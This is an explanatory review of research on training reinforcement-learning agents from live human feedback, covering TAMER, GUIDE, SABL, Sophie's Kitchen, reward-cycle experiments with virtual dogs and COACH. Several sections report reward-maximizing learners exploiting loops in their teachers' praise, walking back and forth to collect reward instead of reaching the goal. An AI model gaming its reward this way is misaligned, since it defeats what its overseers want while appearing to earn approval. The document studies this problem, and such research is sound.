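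### The Tetris and Mountain Car experiments

Nine people trained Tetris agents, with a prize for the best trainer. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone told them nothing about how the agent learned. While each piece was falling, the trainers could press "p" for positive or "n" for negative feedback on the previous piece, and could press several times for emphasis. The instructions suggested punishing anything related to a bad habit and heavily rewarding a desired move when it appeared. Each trainer did two practice runs before the run that counted, which lasted ten games and was expected to take about 15 minutes.

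By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. Among the algorithms that learned without a person, the closest cleared 5 lines in its third game and took 120 games to reach 50. Others learned far more slowly but eventually cleared far more lines, including a genetic algorithm that cleared 586,103 after 3,000 games. Knox and Stone took the scores for these algorithms from earlier publications. They also tried Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates several recent steps at once, and it reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games.

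The average of 66 is only rough, because Tetris scores vary enormously. In the ninth game, one agent cleared 809 lines, which adds 90 to an average over nine trainers. The gap in learning speed is too large for this variation to explain, but it doesn't mean that TAMER is a better way of learning from experience, because the trainers already knew what good Tetris looks like and the other algorithms had to learn this.

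Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they couldn't make the agent any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the algorithm limited the agent's performance, particularly its constant step size and simple weighted sum. They were probably at least partly right, since *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (2010) mentions an improved version that anecdotally scored five to ten times as high.

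For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone recruited 19 trainers, four of them without a background in computer science. They told trainers to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest way to the flag, because they worried that trainers would otherwise settle for any agent that reached it. Each person then trained three agents for 20 episodes each, with the first agent counted as practice. Trainers were told to give feedback promptly, consistently and often, and never for something that had not happened yet.

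The experiment compared TAMER agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), one tuned for the best total reward over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, TAMER agents did better than the 3-episode version throughout. They also beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the two were comparable. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others, though four people are too few to conclude much.

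The episode count excludes the episodes in which the trainers learned to drive and the many runs used to tune Sarsa. It therefore measures how much experience the agent needs once a prepared trainer is available, which is what matters if mistakes are expensive, as with a physical robot. Knox, Stone and Breazeal later used TAMER to train several behaviours on a real robot without changing the algorithm (*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*).

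### Larger models and more trainers

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum of hand-chosen features with a neural network that works from the screen image, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Before anyone gave feedback, they trained part of the network on images from random play to compress two frames of 160 by 160 pixels into 100 numbers. During training, the agent stored every feedback key press and kept relearning from the stored ones. They assumed that a press came between 0.2 and 4 seconds after the action it judged, which at about 20 steps per second spreads a single press over 76 steps.

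Nine trainers each played two games of bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15. After 7 minutes of training, the agents' average score passed the trainers' average, and six of the nine agents ended up outscoring their own trainers. Two games is little practice, so the trainers' scores were easy to beat, but the trainers could evidently recognize better bowling than they could produce. Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, and those agents failed to learn a useful policy, as did two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that used only the game score.

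It is hard to tell from nine trainers whether a method works for people in general. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks. They rated the agent continuously as it learned, by moving a mouse over a window instead of pressing keys. The researchers matched ratings to actions by shifting the ratings back a fixed 1 or 2 seconds, depending on the task. The agent added the environment reward to the rating and maximized the discounted sum of both, so unlike a TAMER agent, it took the future into account. A second network learned to imitate the trainer's ratings and took over the rating after 10 minutes.

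In Bowling, GUIDE did about as well as the alternatives. In two harder tasks, finding a treasure in a maze and catching a fleeing opponent, its success rate, averaged over all 50 trainers, was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions. The cause is unclear because the Deep TAMER agents got cruder feedback, no environment reward and no look-ahead, and any of these could account for the gap. The 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests, such as mentally rotating shapes, trained better agents than the group as a whole.

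Ji and Chen (*Pref-GUIDE*, 2025) reused these recorded ratings without recruiting new trainers. They assumed that a person's standard stays about the same for 5 seconds, so they compared the ten ratings in each 5-second window with one another, making 45 comparisons. They counted near-ties as no preference. For the 15 best test-takers, a model trained on these comparisons taught the agent better than GUIDE's model, which imitates the raw ratings. For all 50 people, it was slightly worse in the treasure task. The best results came from letting all 50 trainers' models vote on each comparison, which suggests that much of the difference between trainers is noise.

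### Feedback as evidence

TAMER and GUIDE both treat a trainer's judgement as a quantity. If a trainer presses "good" three times, the agent expects more feedback for that action than for one that got a single press. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that this misreads the trainer, who may just have been frustrated or enthusiastic. Their agent treats feedback as evidence about which policy the trainer wants. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) had already proposed something similar, but their method learned nothing about the trainer's wishes from silence, which Loftin and colleagues also wanted to use.

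They model the trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. After an action that they consider right, they stay silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise reward it. After one that they consider wrong, they stay silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punish it. The probability of silence therefore depends on whether the action was the one the trainer wanted:

P(silence | wanted) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

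P(silence | not wanted) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the figure on the frozen lake moves down and the trainer does nothing. The agent assumes that the trainer wants exactly one of the four moves on this tile and first gives each a probability of 25%. Let ε be 0.05.

A trainer who mostly rewards might have μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. Silence then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 if "down" was the wanted move, and 0.86 if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the trainer wants "down" becomes

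(0.25 × 0.14) / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) ≈ 0.05.

A trainer who mostly punishes might have μ₊ = 0.9 and μ₋ = 0.1, which swaps the two probabilities:

(0.25 × 0.86) / (0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.14) ≈ 0.67.

So the same silence lowers the probability from 25% to 5% with one trainer and raises it to 67% with the other. An explicit reward would raise it to 86% with either. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is equally likely whether the action is right or wrong, and the probability stays at 25%.

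The algorithm that makes these updates, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), requires the trainer's strategy in advance. I-SABL (inferring SABL) infers the strategy during training. In some states, explicit feedback soon shows which action the trainer wants. The agent can then check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there, and use this to interpret silence elsewhere. In effect, the agent scores each action by its rewards minus its punishments, then adds something for every silence if the trainer mostly punishes, or subtracts something if the trainer mostly rewards.

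### What trainers do, and whether silence helps

Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms online with a virtual dog that had to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran to one of the four edges. The dog's choice affected only the current rat, not where the next one appeared, so its actions were easier to judge than those in Tetris or Mountain Car.

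The researchers sorted the training sessions by whether trainers responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. They found that few people mostly punish:

| Strategy | Volunteers, two studies (227 sessions) | Mechanical Turk, first three studies (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced: responds to both | 93 | 446 |
| Mostly rewards | 125 | 59 |
| Mostly punishes | 6 | 4 |
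| Mostly silent | 3 | 10 |

The two groups differ so much partly because Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring mistakes is a common technique. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience training dogs were significantly more likely to use this technique. The paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, trained a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. Their strategies did not differ significantly between the dog and the robot, or between the snake and the arrow.

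In the first volunteer study, the dog learned live with one of three algorithms. SABL reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions. An algorithm modelled on TAMER, which averaged the feedback for each action and ignored silence, did so in 17%, and a variant that counted silence as a reward of zero did so in 19%. SABL also ignored silence in this study, because the researchers had set it to assume a balanced trainer, so its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit feedback. One likely reason is that SABL counted only the last key press for each rat, so trainers could immediately correct a mistake, whereas the other two algorithms added up all the presses. About 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit feedback was wrong.

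The second volunteer study is the best test of whether interpreting a trainer's silence helps. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which still assumed a balanced trainer. The two algorithms were about equally fast at getting half or three quarters of the policy right, and I-SABL did better only later. This is consistent with the benefit coming from silence, because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence. But only 26 people completed a session, and the sample favoured I-SABL because about three quarters of the sessions began with a trainer who mostly rewarded. The benefit would probably be smaller with trainers like those on Mechanical Turk, most of whom gave feedback on both right and wrong actions.

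Simulated trainers show how much a wrong assumption can cost. In a gridworld of 15 by 15 tiles with 192 possible target policies, Loftin and colleagues counted the steps until the agent identified the right one:

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assumes balanced | SABL, assumes mostly rewards | SABL, assumes mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | failed in most runs |
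| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | failed in most runs | 51 |

Ignoring the trainer's silence makes learning slow but is safer than misreading it, which can prevent the agent from learning at all. Having to infer the trainer's strategy only slightly hurts I-SABL's performance. These are best-case results because the simulated trainers behaved exactly as the algorithms assume.

Another option is to tell trainers what their silence will mean. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried different instructions with 26 people in a version of Pac-Man. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), the result was that instructions can change what silence means, and the agent has to interpret it accordingly to perform well.

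Neither instructions nor inference can help if the person is not taking part. In the virtual-reality experiment in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), 4 of 48 participants never gave feedback. The Tetris trainers who gave up after five games may have been silent early on as a strategy, but their later silence meant only that they saw no point in continuing. I-SABL assumes that a trainer's strategy stays the same throughout, but one of Loftin and colleagues' participants described changing strategy, ignoring mistakes while the dog was "new" and punishing them once it had learned.

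## Do people use reward and punishment as incentives or as messages?

A biscuit given to a dog that comes when called can be an incentive to come again or a message that coming was right. With a single action, the two have the same effect. In a longer task their effects can differ, and an agent built for one kind of teaching may then learn little from the other. The designers of TAMER and SABL each had to assume what people mean by a key press, and other researchers have tried to find out.

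### Rewards for what should happen next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal built the video game *Sophie's Kitchen* for their study *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). In the game, a simulated robot called Sophie has to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them with a spoon, moving the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. Sophie learned from the participants in real time, using Q-learning with a step size α of 0.3 and a discount factor γ of 0.75.

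Participants could send Sophie a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down. The instructions said that if they clicked on an object, Sophie would know the message was about that object. But the algorithm ignored the object and handled every reward the same way. The researchers recorded the clicks only to see what people were trying to say.

Of the 18 participants, 17 managed to teach the task. They could not tell Sophie what to do, and the instructions described the rewards as feedback, yet many used them as guidance. Feedback about the past should concern the object Sophie has just used, but for eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards did. Even clearer evidence is that 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray when Sophie was facing the shelf and it stood there, still empty. Nothing had been achieved with it yet, so the reward must have meant "use this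 next".

A Q-learning agent credits such a reward to the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just put down the spoon and the participant sends +1 for the tray. If all action values are still zero, the value of putting down the spoon rises to 0.3, while the value of picking up the tray stays at 0.

The interface may have encouraged this, because reward was the only way people could communicate with Sophie and they could direct it at particular objects. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people want to tell a learner than of how they understand reward. For the next version, Thomaz and her colleagues planned to separate feedback from guidance by assigning them to the left and right mouse buttons. If a participant pointed at an object before Sophie acted, Sophie would try to choose an action that involved it. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) report, in a companion paper with the same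 main title, that adding guidance significantly improved learning on several measures. Some of the gain could have come from the extra information itself, regardless of how people then used the reward button.

Two other habits do not fit the idea of reward as a neutral score. About 70% of the rewards were positive, and most participants already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on punishment because Sophie showed no visible reaction to it. People also adjusted their feedback to what they saw. Many stopped rewarding particular objects after they correctly noticed that it made no difference. They also gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, they said this was because they had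 realized their feedback was helping.

### Two models of the learner

*Sophie's Kitchen* revealed a mismatch between teachers and one algorithm. To test whether people use feedback as messages or incentives, researchers need to state what a learner would do with the same feedback under each interpretation. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for each kind of learner.

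A reward-maximizing learner treats feedback as a quantity to collect as much of as possible. If the teacher gives feedback f(s, a) for action a in state s, and the action leads to state s′, the value of the action is

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

and the learner takes the action with the highest value. This is what a Q-learning agent works towards when the teacher's feedback replaces the environment reward.

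An action-signaling learner, like SABL, treats feedback as evidence about the target policy π*, the one the teacher wants. After a history h of states, actions and feedback, the probability of each possible policy is

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) · ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

The product covers all the feedback so far. For each action in a state, the learner adds up the probabilities of the policies that contain that action, then takes the action with the highest total.

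The learner needs an assumption about how likely a teacher is to give each response. Ho and colleagues used 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) for a correct action and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) for an incorrect one, where f is the value of the feedback. Suppose the learner can go up or right and starts with a 50% probability that each is correct. It goes up and gets praise worth +0.5. The two formulas give 0.73 and 0.27, so the probability that "up" is correct rises to 73%. A second praise raises it to 88%. After that, more praise only confirms that "up" is correct, so the learner has no reason to go back for it.

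*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues on theoretical grounds that people use reward and punishment as messages. In one example, a mentor praises a student called Allen for writing short, clear sentences. After graduating, Allen gets no more praise but keeps writing this way. A learner who wrote clearly only to get praise would have no reason to continue. The habit makes sense if the learner treats praise as information about what is worth doing, which also lets the learner infer what other actions the teacher would value. Learning this way requires reasoning about the teacher's mind, and Ho and colleagues suggest that this is why humans reward and punish one another so much more than other animals do.

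### The dog that never goes home

The two learners behave differently when feedback contains a positive reward cycle, a loop that gives the learner a net reward each time round. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a task in which a sensible-looking way of teaching creates such a cycle. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles, and its house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The dog should go up twice, then right twice.

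Imagine a teacher who praises the dog (+0.5) for every step forward on the path and for leaving the garden, and scolds it (−0.5) for every step onto a garden tile. The dog goes up, up and right, which puts it next to the house. But instead of going in, it walks down through the garden and back to the start:

| Step | Up | Up | Right | Down | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

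The dog receives four praises and two scoldings, for a total of +1.0, and can then start again. Entering the house would end the walk and the praise, so a reward-maximizing dog that values future rewards as much as present ones never goes home. An action-signaling dog does go home, because it learns from the same feedback that going down into the garden is wrong.

If the dog discounts the future, a loop has to be worth more than going home, and a net gain alone is not enough. Suppose the teacher gives treats worth +1 when the dog enters the house. From the tile beside the house, the dog can also take a shorter loop: down into the garden (−0.5), left onto the path (+0.5), up (+0.5) and right (+0.5). Repeating this forever is worth

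0.5 · (−1 + γ + γ² + γ³) / (1 − γ⁴)

With γ = 0.9, that comes to about 2.1, more than the 1 for going home, so the dog keeps circling. With γ = 0.8, it comes to about 0.8, so the dog goes home. The break-even γ is about 0.83. A TAMER agent, which uses γ = 0, would go straight in.

A teacher can remove the loops by rewarding only the arrival at the house or by punishing detours more severely, but can easily miss a loop. If the teacher replaces each scolding with an electric shock worth −1, the six-step loop adds up to zero, but the shorter one still adds up to +0.5. *Social is special* uses this difficulty as its main argument against teaching by incentives. As a task grows, the teacher has to foresee more detours and set the punishment for each.

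### Judging single steps

In the first 2015 experiment, 39 people recruited online each saw 24 dogs, and each dog took a single scripted step from one tile to another. Together, the steps covered every possible move. After each step, participants set a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The instructions described the scale as balanced, meaning that responses equally far from the middle were equally strong.

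The feedback for the six steps of the loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Ho and colleagues found only one person whose responses looked designed for a dog that maximizes reward.

The total depends on the slider values, and a participant might think one shock outweighs any number of treats, so the researchers also asked which sequences a dog would like. About nine in ten participants thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. The 2019 paper reanalyses the experiment using these preferences instead of the slider values and checks several loops. Again, 36 of 39 people had created at least one loop that, judging by their own answers, the dog would enjoy.

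So people apparently did not think that dogs are indifferent to their total reward. But they may not have noticed the loop, because they judged the steps in random order, with a different dog each time, and no dog walked in a circle.

The slider's labels might also have mattered, since a shock seems like an incentive and a scolding seems like a message. For the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a scale with only physical treatment (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only verbal feedback (harsh scolding, scolding, praise, strong praise). The results hardly differed, with 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second producing a positive cycle.

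### Teachers who reward any step on the path

Not everyone who created a loop was sending the message that the action-signaling model assumes. When Ho and colleagues grouped the participants of the first experiment by their patterns of feedback, they found two large groups of 17 people each, plus five who fitted neither. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, and punished any step into the garden. The researchers call this state training. (The 2019 analysis, with a different measure of similarity, gives groups of 15 and 16, with eight left over.)

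A state trainer creates an even simpler loop, because the dog can walk back and forth on the path and get praise for every step. An action-signaling learner would also struggle with this feedback. Halfway up the left side, it gets praise both for going up and for going back down, so it can't tell from the praise which is right. These people were not teaching either model learner the route step by step.

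Twelve of the 17 had mentioned going to the house when they described the task beforehand, so most had understood the goal. Ho and colleagues suggest that the teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later, or may have expected the dog to recognize path and garden as types of ground. The design probably encouraged them too, because someone who sees an unfamiliar dog take one step can easily judge whether it is allowed to be there. Either way, praise still works as a message, but it means "this is allowed" rather than "this is the next step".

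### Rewards that fade

Teachers normally see one learner improve, so the second experiment of 2015 had 37 people train a single dog for eight game days. They were told that their bonus depended on how well the dog would later do by itself. The dog followed a script whatever the participant did. It moved at random on the first two days, improved over the next three, walked straight home on days six and seven, and walked the six-step loop on day eight. The participants believed the dog was responding to them, since nobody chose "not responsive at all" when asked how responsive it had been to their feedback.

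They also judged the dog's ability well. Their ratings of its skill after each day closely followed the share of its moves that the script had set to be correct (mean correlation 0.93, or 0.95 in the 2019 paper). It is less certain how well they judged its improvement from one day to the next, because the two papers give correlations of 0.85 and 0.44 for the same experiment.

On the last day, 24 of the 37 participants still gave the loop a net reward, and the average was +0.67. This is weaker than the result for isolated steps. Participants gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the days went by, so they might eventually have removed the loop.

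To find out, Ho and colleagues had another 41 people train a dog that walked home perfectly for seven days before it took the loop. This time the average was +0.19, not significantly different from zero. Rewards for the correct steps along the way had shrunk further but were still clearly above zero.

Fading rewards fit the idea that people use rewards as incentives better than steady rewards would. A trainer who wants a dog to work without treats has to phase them out, and by the end, this loop no longer gave a net reward on average. But a reward-maximizing dog would have received the large rewards first and started circling in the first few days. It might never have produced the week of perfect walks that led people to reduce the rewards. This problem doesn't show up with the scripted dog because it improves regardless of the feedback.

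People who use praise as a message also have a reason to reduce it, since a dog that has gone home correctly seven times does not need to be told again that the first step was right. People may also have grown bored with the task, or judged each step against the dog's current policy and so rewarded routine success less. In *Sophie's Kitchen*, by contrast, people gave more rewards per action as training went on, but Sophie was still learning and the counts don't measure the size of the rewards. We therefore can't tell from fading alone which reading is right.

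### Learners that exploit the loop

A better test is to let a learner exploit the feedback and see whether the teacher responds. In Experiment 3a of the 2019 paper, 180 people each trained one live learner for ten game days of up to ten steps. They had five buttons, from shock to biscuit. The dog followed what it had learned 80% of the time and otherwise tried something else. Its algorithm was one of six:

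| Type | How it learns | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing, model-free | by trial and error, with Q-learning | starts by expecting nothing, or expects high rewards everywhere |
| Reward-maximizing, model-based | knows where each step leads and plans ahead | starts by expecting nothing, or expects high rewards everywhere |
| Action-signaling | infers the target policy | starts with all 2,592 policies equally likely, or favours policies that make sense if each tile is good, bad or neutral |

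Before recruiting anyone, the researchers used simulated teachers to check that the learners could be taught. One simulated teacher gave a high reward for entering the house from the path and punished steps into the garden or backwards. It could teach all six learners. Another, which rewarded every correct step, succeeded mainly with the action-signaling learners.

The human teachers got results like those of the second simulated teacher. All six kinds of learner came to stay on the path, with no significant difference between them, but only the action-signaling learners consistently went into the house. The others walked back and forth, collecting rewards. Among the reward-maximizing learners, those that planned ahead did worse than those that learned by trial and error, and those that expected high rewards everywhere did worse than those that expected none. The better an algorithm was at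 finding reward, the less often it did what its teacher wanted. The simpler learners sometimes went into the house only because they had not discovered that they could keep collecting rewards by walking back and forth.

If the teachers had recognized that the dog was exploiting their praise, they should have praised the intermediate steps less, but they rewarded these steps about as much with the reward-maximizing learners as with the action-signaling ones (p = 0.86). They even gave somewhat larger rewards to the dogs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting the praise.

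Random steps could have hidden the problem, since a teacher might think a dog had turned back by chance. In Experiment 3b, another 180 people taught dogs that never took random steps. The overall result was the same, and there was again no sign that teachers cut the rewards.

In Experiment 3c, the learner was Alex, a virtual four-year-old boy who had to walk to the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet. Feedback ranged from harsh scolding to high praise. The 180 teachers succeeded more often with the action-signaling versions of Alex, as they had with the dogs, and their feedback did not differ detectably between the six learners. The pattern is therefore not specific to how people treat pets. It may not extend to real children, because the teachers knew Alex was virtual, and real children have wishes of their own and can object.

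These results show more than the scripted experiments could, because the feedback had consequences and teachers persisted with it even when it failed. It is less clear how ingrained the habit is, because teachers had only ten days of at most ten steps each to work out that the dog was turning back for the praise. Sophie's teachers did change their behaviour when the object rewards had no effect, but it is much easier to notice that a button does nothing than to work out that your own praise is causing the problem.

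### Messages, or incentives for the next step?

People who create loops are not designing incentives competently for a learner that looks far ahead, but they are not necessarily sending messages either. They may think of praise as an incentive and expect the dog to care only about the next reward. "It got a biscuit for stepping right, so it will step right again" is reasoning about incentives, and it leads to the same feedback in the garden task. This reasoning would work well with a learner whose γ is close to zero, but Ho and colleagues did not vary γ in their live experiments.

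Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, did vary how the algorithm learned. They reasoned that people will teach an algorithm best when it learns the way they assume a learner does. Participants taught a simulated dog on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog learned in real time from feedback they gave on a slider between −1 and +1, and they had at most 40 steps to teach it to go right from every tile. The dog always started on the tile next to the door, so if the teacher only praised it for going to the door, it would rarely see the other tiles. A good teacher first has to drive it left, away from the door, and then teach it to go right.

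The researchers recruited 791 people and analysed 749, each of whom trained three dogs. An optimal teacher, which the researchers computed with a separate learning algorithm, needed 11 steps on average, whatever the dog's γ. People needed more than 20 even when they succeeded, and their success depended strongly on the learner:

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
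| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Action-signaling, adds up the feedback | 30–33% |
| Action-signaling, averages the feedback | 26–27% |

The ranges cover two versions of the display. All participants could see the dog's current action values, labelled as its preferences, and half could also preview how these would change as they moved the slider. The preview made no significant difference to the success rate (p = 0.42), though it slightly reduced the number of steps in successful training. So even people who could see what one response would do had difficulty with a γ of 0.9, because they would have had to plan several responses ahead.

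The result for γ agrees with the garden experiments. The result for the action-signaling learners contradicts them less than it seems to, although these learners should have been the easiest to teach if people send messages. Chuang and colleagues show that an action-signaling learner of this type acts just like one that adds up the feedback for each action and picks the highest total. So does the action-signaling learner in the garden that started with all policies equally likely, because under its formulas each response of size f multiplies the odds in favour of the action by e^(2f). A Q-learning agent with γ = 0 also looks only at the feedback for each action, but it weights old feedback differently.

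How heavily a learner weighs new feedback matters when a teacher has to reverse a lesson. Suppose a dog has received three treats of +1 for going left, and the teacher now wants it to go right. In Chuang and colleagues' Q-learning dogs, the step size α was 0.9. With γ = 0, the value of going left is 0.999 after the three treats, and a single shock of −1 lowers it to 0.1 × 0.999 − 0.9, or about −0.8. Going right, still at 0, then has the higher value. A learner that adds up or averages the feedback would need four shocks before going right had the higher value. With only 40 steps in all, this difference probably explains much of the gap between equally short-sighted learners.

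The experiment is therefore better evidence of what kind of learner people expect than of whether they send messages. People do best with a learner that responds to the latest feedback at once and does not look ahead, and Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume such a learner when they teach. Their ranking excludes 203 dogs that learned in fewer steps than the optimal teacher needs on average, because the researchers attributed these successes to luck. It also comes from one unusual task, and nobody has shown that the same settings would be best in the garden. There is also reason for caution about γ alone, because 17 of 18 people succeeded with a γ of 0.75 in *Sophie's Kitchen*, though they could train for as long as they liked.

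The row of tiles also shows that people's messages are not always about the final goal. A teacher may praise the dog for walking away from the door, even though that step is wrong under the target policy. The teacher means the praise as an instruction for now, much as Sophie's teachers did when they praised an empty tray, but an action-signaling learner treats the step as always correct and then has to unlearn it.

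## Why does feedback change as the agent improves?

People who train an agent usually give a lot of feedback at the start and little later, like the Tetris trainers who stopped after five games. In the largest experiment with TAMER, 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam trained live agents in Infinite Mario, a test version of the Super Mario video game. Their feedback rose early in training and then dropped sharply (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016, *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*).

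One possible reason is that people get tired of pressing buttons, as Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Trainers may also stop giving feedback because they are satisfied with the agent. Or they may judge each action against what the agent usually does, so that a move they would have praised early in training seems routine once the agent has improved.

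These explanations imply different patterns of feedback. A tired trainer responds less to everything, including mistakes. A satisfied trainer stops when the agent is good enough and should start again if it gets worse. A trainer who compares each action with the agent's usual behaviour may keep responding, but praise a mediocre move by a poor agent and criticize the same move by a good one. The fading rewards for the virtual dog that kept walking home correctly fit all three explanations.

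### The same step from a bad, an alright and a good dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's feedback changes as the agent improves. Mechanical Turk participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider like the one in the garden experiments, but with a range of −50 to 50.

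The dog followed a script for three episodes. In the first two, it behaved as its label suggested. In the third, every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the responses to its first step:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

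Feedback after a bad dog differed significantly from feedback after an alright or good dog (p < 0.01 for both), but feedback did not differ significantly between the alright and good dogs.

Fatigue can't explain this result, because the sessions were short and a tired participant would leave the slider near the middle, where it started, instead of moving it to the other side. The result also contradicts the assumption in TAMER and SABL that a trainer's opinion of an action in a given state stays the same throughout training. Fatigue and satisfaction could still matter in longer sessions. Participants had to respond to every step, so the experiment measured their opinion of each step, not how often they would have chosen to respond.

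It is less clear what participants were comparing the step with. If they had compared it only with the dog's usual behaviour, the dog that had always been alright should have scored about zero, because it did nothing new. Instead it got the lowest average. Perhaps participants were annoyed that the dog was repeating a detour they had already marked down twice. Not everyone rewarded the bad dog for improving, either. Its mean score is so far below the median that some participants must have given clearly negative feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

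### Judging an action by its advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback behaves roughly like the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, so V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by these probabilities.

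Suppose an agent has three possible actions in some state, worth 0, 5 and 10, and already behaves well everywhere else. The advantage of each action depends on the agent's habits in that state:

| What the agent usually does | V(s) | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes each equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

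The middle action's advantage is +5 when the agent usually takes the worst action and −5 when it usually takes the best, though its value is 5 in both cases. MacGlashan and colleagues looked for this reversal with the dog. Praise would also fade even if the trainer never tired, because the best action's advantage shrinks from 10 to 0 as the agent adopts it (last column).

Criticism should not fade in the same way. A good agent that takes the worst action still deserves −10, the strongest response in the table. It will get little criticism overall because it makes few mistakes, but a trainer who stays silent after a rare blunder is probably tired or no longer watching. Researchers could therefore tell the explanations apart by checking how people respond to mistakes late in training, instead of only counting total feedback.

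If feedback followed the advantage, praise and criticism should also balance, because the advantages in each state sum to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action. But real feedback seems to favor praise. People gave more praise than punishment in *Sophie's Kitchen*, and *How Humans Teach Agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) found the same in every condition of two Tetris experiments. Besides wanting to encourage the agent, trainers may be slow to notice that it has improved. If they compare its current moves with its earlier policy, most will seem better than usual.

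### Letting the trainer's feedback change the policy directly

If feedback resembles an advantage, an agent can use it in a different way from TAMER. Many reinforcement learning algorithms have two parts, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), MacGlashan and colleagues replace the critic with the trainer. After each action, the agent changes its policy by

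Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the step size and f is the feedback. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in this direction, criticism moves it in the opposite direction, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rare actions larger updates, which makes up for how seldom they occur.

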